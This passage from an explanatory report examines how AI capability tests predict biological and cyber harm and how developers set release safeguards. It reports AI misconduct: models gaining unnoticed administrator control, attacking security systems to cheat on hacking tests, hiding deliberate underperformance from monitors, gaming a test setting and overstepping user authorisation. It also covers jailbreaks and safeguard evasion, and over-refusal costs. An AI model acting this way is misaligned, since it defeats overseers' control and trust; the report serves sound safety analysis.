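Anthropic objected that GAO had not tested what people could do without a chatbot and so had no measure of uplift. This is the main weakness of the test. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and that much of it was on the internet. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that GAO said the chatbots had completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. That would be a large uplift in speed, but GAO did not measure it. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation.

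Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings and asked for more detail so it could reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The company did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system.

Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google's newer ones were better protected. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also said it had strengthened its safeguards. It said it moderates accounts according to risk and ranks the paid American accounts GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, an attacker with a free or foreign account might have met stronger safeguards, though the test doesn't show how much stronger.

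OpenAI said the report did not always distinguish ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. OpenAI also sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. Astra refused the requests that had led to three responses OpenAI considered violations of its policies. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the 325 responses violated the policies.

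Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this comparison. Repeating old requests also makes a newer model look safer than it would be against a live investigator, who could reword a request after each refusal.

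## Do test scores predict harm in the world?

A high score on a capability test can exaggerate how dangerous a model is, because a real attack involves more than a test does. A low score is usually weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it's dangerous, because a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Attackers have used models in enough real intrusions to give a rough check on both inferences for cyberattacks, but there is no such record for biology.

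### From a high score to danger

Suppose an attack has seven steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the chance for the whole attack becomes:

0.9 × 0.5^6 ≈ 1.4%

A test of that one step would show a large improvement, but the attacker would still fail more than 98% of the time. Most tests cover only one or a few steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. It finds that existing tests mostly measure planning and part of the third stage, which depends on laboratory knowledge. The later stages, where a failure would stop the attack, have no agreed tests.

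Tests also leave out people trying to stop the attacker. No security staff responded on AISI's cyber ranges, even on Zero Energy. Suppose a model completes all seven steps of an undefended test every time, but the defenders of a real network have a 20% chance of stopping it at each step. It would complete about 21% of its attacks on that network (0.8^7).

Test scores also leave out the difficulty of getting materials. The novices in Active Site's trial received a laboratory and supplies that a real attacker would have to obtain. Motive matters too, and Transformer questions whether someone planning a mass shooting would choose a biological weapon over a gun even if they had the option. Criminals also don't always adopt useful tools right away. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics had held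 back their use of AI, though researchers said in July 2026 that these barriers were starting to fall.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* allows for such omissions by estimating each of them from historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan attacks. The estimated chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic in a given year then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimated harm is still large, at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on a few very bad outcomes that nobody has observed.

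### Why a chain may be stronger than it looks

Multiplying average success rates can make an attack look harder than it is. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average at every step is 50%, as before. But the skilled attackers complete all seven steps in 0.8^7, or 21%, of their attacks, so the success rate for the whole group is about 10%, rather than the 0.8% from multiplying the averages. Anterola and colleagues point out that the multiplication is exact only if each figure is the chance that someone who passed the earlier steps passes that one.

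Attackers can also retry. If an attacker gets two independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing it rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to about 13%. Retries help less if a failure alerts the defenders or destroys scarce materials.

A model may help at several steps at once. Raising the chance of success at all seven steps from 50% to 60% gives an overall chance of 0.6^7, or 2.8%, about twice the result of raising a single step to 90%. Yet a test of any one step would show only a modest improvement.

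Some steps also have more than one route. An intruder might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. If the two routes have independent chances of success p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is:

P(step) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If a step can be completed by either of two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the step succeeds 75% of the time. Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to obtaining materials and to delivery in a biological attack, where they think a single estimate understates the danger.

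Even if these replies are right, a real bottleneck still limits an attack's chance of success. If two physical steps each succeed 5% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 0.25% of the time, even with a model that made every other step certain. The researchers think physical steps currently limit biological attacks in this way, but that laboratory automation and design tools are weakening the barrier.

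The expected harm also depends on how many people try:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The seven-step attack, with a 1.4% success rate, would succeed about once or twice in 100 attempts and about 1,400 times in 100,000. An unreliable model can therefore do a lot of damage in fraud or computer crime, where attempts are frequent and take little effort.

### From a low score to safety

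Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a model could do better than it did in their tests. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

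They add that a model may learn during a task. It might start with most of the skills an attack requires and pick up the rest from documents or its own earlier attempts. Testing each skill separately could then produce low scores for a model that could do the whole task. Evaluators may also fail to think of the relevant attack and never test for it.

Predicting the abilities of the next model is harder still. Early-warning thresholds work only if a weaker sign appears well before the dangerous ability does. But the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or both may appear together. In either case, a low score today is poor evidence about a later model.

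The strongest reply is that a safety argument only needs to show that the people in the threat model couldn't bring out an ability with the resources they have, not that the ability is absent under all conditions. A developer can use tasks easier than the real harm, set a conservative threshold, and test a helpful-only version with more computing power than a criminal could afford. If the model still fails, the developer has good reason to think a criminal would fail too. The 2024 safety case template described earlier takes this approach to cyberattacks.

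Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They say evaluations could in principle assess misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they doubt that evaluators meet this condition in practice. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a state, and they lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart's stronger objection concerns models that act on their own, because such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator knew how to bring out.

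Attackers also benefit from their numbers. If each of 200 outside groups has an independent 1% chance of finding a method the evaluators missed, the chance that at least one group finds such a method is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. That group may then share the method with the rest. The reply therefore works best for poorly equipped attackers soon after a test, and it needs new evidence whenever somebody publishes a better agent program.

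### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its model Claude for espionage (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). By Anthropic's figures, Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*). People got past Claude's safeguards and did the remaining 10–20% of the work.

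The model's share of the work doesn't measure uplift, because skilled spies might have broken into the same organisations without a model, though more slowly. But if staff time limited the group, a model that did 80–90% of the work would let the same people run five to ten times as many operations.

Anthropic's 2025 account attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) refers to "suspected" Chinese state hackers, and Anthropic also used "suspected" when it mentioned the campaign again in 2026. State involvement is therefore less certain than Anthropic's original wording suggests.

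The campaign suggests that a low score does not prove a model is safe. According to Anterola and colleagues, no model released before 2026 completed AISI's range The Last Ones. The version of Claude that the attackers used would therefore presumably have scored zero for completed attacks, yet it did most of the work in the campaign. The range tests what a model can do alone, but the attackers could take over wherever Claude got stuck.

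### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its cyber cases show how attackers divided the work.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns and parts of the intrusions, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and refined Claude's instructions | Consistent with Russian state espionage, according to Anthropic |
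| Espionage and a search for software flaws, with about 50 organisations targeted | Looked for flaws around the clock, wrote exploits, scouted networks | Built the system, used its findings and took part in intrusions | Chinese speakers, likely in Changsha, two of them identified as students |
| Data theft and extortion | Tested stolen credentials, explored networks and extracted data | Set general goals | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters |
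| Attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped develop an exploit, scouted targets and reviewed code | One person chose the targets and managed the agents | A French-speaking activist, not named |

The speed of some of these operations suggests real uplift. In one of the extortion cases, attackers copied login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But Anthropic had no comparison group, and it judged uplift by whether AI appeared to increase an operation's speed, scale or depth. This is much weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

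Anthropic links the first operation to Russia partly because of its language, methods and targets, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) calls the link "suspected". Anthropic describes the operators of the second in some detail but does not name a state sponsor.

The attackers in these cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The recorded harm therefore didn't involve the models with the best test scores. Access and safeguards may explain this, so the cases don't show that the stronger models would be less useful to an attacker.

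Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how often misuse succeeds. They do include failures. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the ability to coordinate the parts of an operation now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. If so, tests of a whole attack should predict harm better than puzzles that isolate one technique.

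### Intrusions with ARTEX

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network security. It relies on outside models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, which it directs as agents. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that criminals and states were using it, and that the FBI said it let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

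*FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a program that uses language models to scan networks, find and exploit weaknesses, and steal data. Users choose a model and state their objectives in ordinary language. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, and attributed this to the models' balance of capability, cost and weak guardrails. An attacker may therefore choose a cheap, compliant model over the one with the highest test score.

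ARTEX first appeared in July 2026. Anyone who had tested those models earlier, with a weaker agent program, could have underestimated what criminals would soon be able to do with them.

The FBI said that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. These were the fastest cases, not the average, according to International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but its speed partly makes up for this by leaving defenders little time to respond before the attackers reach their goal.

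Reports of an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise show how easily targets get counted as victims. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says it led to attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 environments and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 of them, about 7%, as compromised.

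In another campaign, an espionage group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%. Both campaigns' percentages are rough, since investigators may have missed some victims. They are far below the 100% success rates of the best models on Zero Energy, but the models, targets and measures of success all differ. The 7% success rate in the other campaign still produced 162 victims, because the attackers could try thousands of targets.

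Attackers also used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal data of about 67,000 people. International Business Times Australia reports that these institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. A test on a hardened network can therefore understate the danger to real targets with weaker security.

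Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with China. CrowdStrike did not link the hacking of the South Korean banks to a known group, but it said with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). It based this partly on the tool's Chinese origin, which is weak evidence because anyone could download the software.

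### Why cyber has better evidence than biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn test results in both fields into estimates of expected harm, using the formula above. For cyberattacks, they could draw on records of software flaws, reports of breaches and cyber range results. A bad estimate of any of the three factors will eventually conflict with what happens, and researchers can then correct it.

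The estimates are still very uncertain. The researchers started from a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year. That result is proportional to the starting figure, so the range alone would allow anything from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Many of the other inputs were the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation left out the benefits to defenders, who can use the same models.

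Their work also shows that a range score may be far from the rate of success in the world. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of attempts. But when the researchers multiplied expert estimates for each phase of a ransomware attack (locking a company's data and demanding payment), they got about an 8% chance of success. The 4.5% and 7% in the ARTEX campaigns are closer to 8% than to 60%, though they concern different attacks. The researchers used the range result for this part of their total, so they may have overstated the harm there.

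In biology, none of the three factors has useful data behind it. The observed frequency of sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such attacks succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, but there have been too few attacks to check their estimates against. Existing tests don't fill the gap, because no single test combines coverage of the whole path, room for higher scores and support from independent groups.

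For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a common warning level for cyberattacks but only describe what one for biology would require. The cyber warning would apply once a model completed The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the warning, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with their method, a single success always puts it above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the warning. Ten runs would also miss a model with a true completion rate of 5% more than half the time.

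The evidence is better for cyberattacks because a test can cover most of an attack, a program can check the outcome, and real attacks happen often enough to expose mistakes. Incident reports confirm that models help attackers, but they lack comparison groups and reliable counts of failed attempts, so they don't show exactly how much harm a given test score predicts.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

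Uplift trials measure harm more directly than benchmarks do, but they take months. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to predict the uplift from new models:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each B is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the earlier trials. Evaluators would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. The benchmarks would differ by field, so a prediction for cyberattacks might combine programming and exploit-writing scores. The researchers have not yet fitted the formula to data.

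Anthropic's trials with laboratory protocols suggest that a better knowledge score need not mean more uplift. Anterola and colleagues list uplift ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The models scored roughly 35% and 38% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a straight line through these points adds 0.05 to the ratio for each percentage point. Opus 4.6 scored about 42%, which gives a predicted ratio of 2.17, but Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Two points are far too few to fit a serious formula, and the disagreement could be noise.

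Trial results also vary. Among the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an uplift of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon, while a later Anthropic study gives 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task. Fitting weights to such results would require many more trials, with larger groups and consistent methods.

Using a safe proxy task adds another problem, because evaluators can't run the harmful task to check that the results carry over. The researchers suggest checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar safe tasks, and then extending the prediction to the harmful one, but that last step still depends on judgement. In cybersecurity, evaluators can come much closer to a direct check by using authorised attacks. Yet eight of the nine entries in the researchers' table of uplift studies concern biological,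 chemical or related weapons, and one concerns cyberattacks.

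## How do test results decide release and safeguards?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing exactly how much harm its test scores predict. The largest developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they promise to strengthen safeguards or not release the model. So far, models that crossed a threshold have usually been released for sale with stronger safeguards, and only vetted customers could use their most dangerous abilities.

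### From a score to a release

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can take over the imitation company network. The developer compares this result with its threshold for cyberattacks and decides the model has crossed it. It trains the model to refuse to help with attacks, adds a filter, and plans identity checks for customers who do security work. Then it has people attack these safeguards and estimates how much harm people could still do with the model. If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, it releases the model on stated terms, such as who may use it and for what. Otherwise it strengthens the safeguards and tests them again.

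Capability tests inform only part of the decision to release a model. The rest depends on how often the safeguards fail. A developer that measures a model's skill accurately can still release it unsafely if it overestimates how well its filter works.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. For GPT-6 Astra, both relied on a confidential safeguards report. OpenAI published only a summary of the report because some details could help attackers. As a result, outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

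### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table uses the 2025 edition of the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
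|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a person | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |
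| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | – |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Can stand in for scarce human expertise in making new weapons, with potential damage far beyond past catastrophes | – |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

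OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between known weapons and new ones. Google DeepMind defines its levels by expected harm, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, because such a model could do damage before release. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

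These definitions don't specify test scores, so someone has to decide what score counts as "meaningful help". For the High level in biology, OpenAI sets most of its indicative thresholds at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. It can't do the same for the Critical level, which concerns new threats, so it relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult.

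The exact threshold can affect a test's result. In one of the Critical tests, a model must predict which altered versions of a harmless virus will package their genetic material successfully. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the experts had chosen 0.500, Astra would have crossed the threshold on that test, although it fell well short on the other three.

### "Cannot rule out"

Developers often add safeguards before they have shown that a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had ruled this out for earlier models. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters for weapons-related requests and tighter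 security for the model's parameters.

Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other software, as High in biology, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI cited this decision as a precedent when it gave GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025.

A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof, because a developer must add safeguards unless it has strong evidence that a model has not crossed a threshold. Suppose the evidence gives a 20% chance that a model has crossed it. A developer that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure would not add them here, but one that adds them unless the chance is below 5% would. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the chance is between 5% and 95%, which is probably the case for many of the models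 discussed here because capability tests are so uncertain.

The 5% cutoff matches the earlier calculation, which assumed that missing a dangerous ability does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm. Developers rarely publish such a cutoff, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt is enough to require safeguards. How cautious the rule is also depends on the strength of the tests, because a developer could run weak ones and then say it had ruled out an ability.

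Such precautions tend to last. More than a year after ChatGPT agent was released, OpenAI still described its High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology as precautionary. Two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the indicative threshold may be saturated. OpenAI says laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion. Active Site's trial is a poor reason to lift safeguards on Astra, because it tested models from mid-2025.

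### What caution costs legitimate users

SecureBio's BioTIER prompts give a rough measure of how often safeguards block harmless requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thinks models should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

The number of harmless requests blocked for each hazardous one stopped depends on how rare hazardous requests are. Suppose one biology request in a thousand is hazardous. Out of a million requests, the newer safeguards would stop about 167 more hazardous ones and block about 37,000 more harmless ones, or about 220 for each extra hazardous request stopped. The true ratio could be very different, because BioTIER's prompts aren't a sample of what people ask. Even this ratio might be acceptable if a blocked request could have led to mass deaths, but the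 safeguards would be refusing students and researchers who had done nothing wrong.

Safeguards especially hinder security workers because their ordinary tasks look like attacks. A defender may need to write a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real and worth fixing. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's tests. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned that its monitoring might also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

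### Similar scores, different releases

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. AISI's tests found the two models about equally good at cyberattacks, so their scores can't explain the different decisions.

Both companies stayed within their own rules. Anthropic's scaling policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and the company said the policy did not require it to withhold the model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, which permits public release once safeguards are in place. Anthropic thought giving defenders a head start was worth delaying access for everyone else, while OpenAI relied more on refusals and filters.

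One company's decision also changes how much risk the other's would add. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, an attacker who could get around its safeguards needed Mythos Preview less, so releasing Mythos Preview would have added less risk than before. But if every developer reasons this way, the most permissive one sets the standard for the rest.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections and ran more tests. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began releasing the model.

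Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI did not rest this conclusion on that score because it thought contamination might have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI gave more weight to tests in which experts supervised the model but could not offer it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the public version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

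These tests are good evidence that the model can work without human help. They are weaker evidence that it meets the "many" requirement in OpenAI's definition, because they covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular also found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in several other products, which partly makes up for this narrow coverage.

OpenAI then had to guard against malicious users and against Astra attacking something without permission. Astra may refuse a request. If it answers, a fast filter flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model examines those and can block the answer. For riskier uses, another filter monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI may also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help.

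Layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyber requests in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test. If an outer filter missed 10% of harmful requests and failed independently of the model, 0.85% would get past both. If the filter also missed every request the model failed to refuse, 8.5% would get past both. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its filters.

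In biology, OpenAI also relies on the likelihood that a novice would need tailored help many times. BioTIER suggests that about 17.1% of hazardous requests get through. If an attacker needs ten answers and each request succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is about 1 in 47 million. With five tries for each answer, the chance rises to about 0.7%. Someone with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests, could do far better, because the chances would no longer be independent.

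OpenAI therefore searched for universal jailbreaks. Part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time for the model under attack alone. The testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which a real attacker couldn't. They found new methods that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria, which considered how much forbidden help a method unlocked and how much skill the model lost. Methods that fell short of those criteria may still exist.

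The second danger, that Astra acts without permission, required another monitor, which can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model and doesn't check each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also can't pause tasks when developers connect to the model in one particular way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the models to score badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the models' reasoning detected nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors on a test of hazardous knowledge, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in secret. Astra did this only when told to, so the result doesn't show that its biology scores were too low. But those scores were OpenAI's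 reason for not applying Critical safeguards in biology, and OpenAI now has less assurance that a future model's low scores will be genuine.

### Staged and vetted access

OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. It had also started GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, and continued testing with partners during it. A preview gives a developer time to find faults, but it reveals little about rare misuse. If 1,000 preview customers cause no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. The rate among the public could be higher, since developers choose trustworthy customers for a preview.

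The public version of Astra can review code for security but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Vetted defenders can get fewer refusals through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. With the programme's Daybreak Blue setting, Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploits, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of authorised practice attacks, up from 7.4%. It still completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of advanced cyber tasks beyond the setting's purpose.

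Vetting reduces how much safeguards hinder legitimate users, but it also makes their accounts worth stealing. Individual members must therefore turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Small organisations and independent researchers may also find it harder than large companies to prove that they deserve access.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws, which the company introduced on 5 November 2026 and offered to defenders through Daybreak. Twelve days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated as Critical. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that individual subscribers, businesses and universities could use the new model from the first day, and that developers paid $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

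PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objected that OpenAI was openly selling an ability that it had called too risky for general release two weeks earlier. The underlying skill may be comparable, but ordinary customers don't get all of it. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI responded to questions about AISI's tests by saying that the public version has stricter limits and that its cybersecurity functions require separate approval. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals only for a smaller group approved for a setting called Daybreak Red. The objection still matters because a customer who defeats the safeguards gets a much more capable attacker than GPT-5.5 was.

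GPT-Rosalind-6 is an even clearer example of how a developer can set terms for a configuration of a model rather than for the model itself. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, but only approved organisations can use it. If OpenAI had based access on capability alone, it would have had to treat the two identically.

### A model held back for its conduct

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. Filters for malicious requests would not have solved this problem of propensity, because the user might have asked for something harmless.

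OpenAI had used similar evidence in favour of GPT-6 Astra. It gave models very hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra was the more capable attacker, but on this evidence it was less likely to attack without permission. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate set of simulated coding tasks.

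A capability threshold would not have produced either result. A less capable model can be more dangerous to release if it oversteps its instructions more often, so a developer has to test both how capable a model is and how often it oversteps.

### Who should decide?

Critics object that the company selling a model also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides what the results mean. OpenAI, for example, retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and introduced three new ones with Astra. It had sensible reasons, including that some early versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers in one old test from a badly named setting. But a company could also change its tests to avoid an inconvenient result, and outsiders would struggle to tell why it had changed them.

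They also have little time to object. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating two days before release and published the full system card on release day. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also appeared on the day that model went on sale.

Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so GPT-6.2 Astra could be considerably better at cyberattacks than GPT-6 Astra and still have the same rating. He credits OpenAI with openly admitting that the newer model had reached OpenAI's High level for AI research, but he doubts that the company's protections would be enough when they were most needed.

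Developers can argue that they know their models best and can fix faults quickly. They can read a model's private reasoning, test versions without safeguards and change the training. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating and delayed the release, though a lower rating would have been better for business. This is some evidence that a company can judge its own model honestly, at least when the results are as clear as Astra's.

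Outside testing addresses part of the criticism. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra, and its findings on a later model led OpenAI to supply a safer variant. But the developer decides what the testers can use and for how long. AISI couldn't finish testing how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Outside testers also usually advise rather than decide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had requested no changes to its safety measures. Because the review was voluntary, it is unclear what would have happened if they had requested changes. Better access for testers would improve the evidence, but the conflict of interest would remain unless someone outside the company could also stop a release.

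### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to giving someone that power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model's withdrawal.

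A voluntary code of practice covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Signatories are supposed to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks and explain how they assess their models. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe particular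 tests or a score that would prevent release.

In California, a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The penalty makes the company's promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise less. A threshold that depends on "meaningful" help is harder to enforce than one that names a test and a score.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, while California generally allows 15 days.

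## What changes when a model's weights are public?

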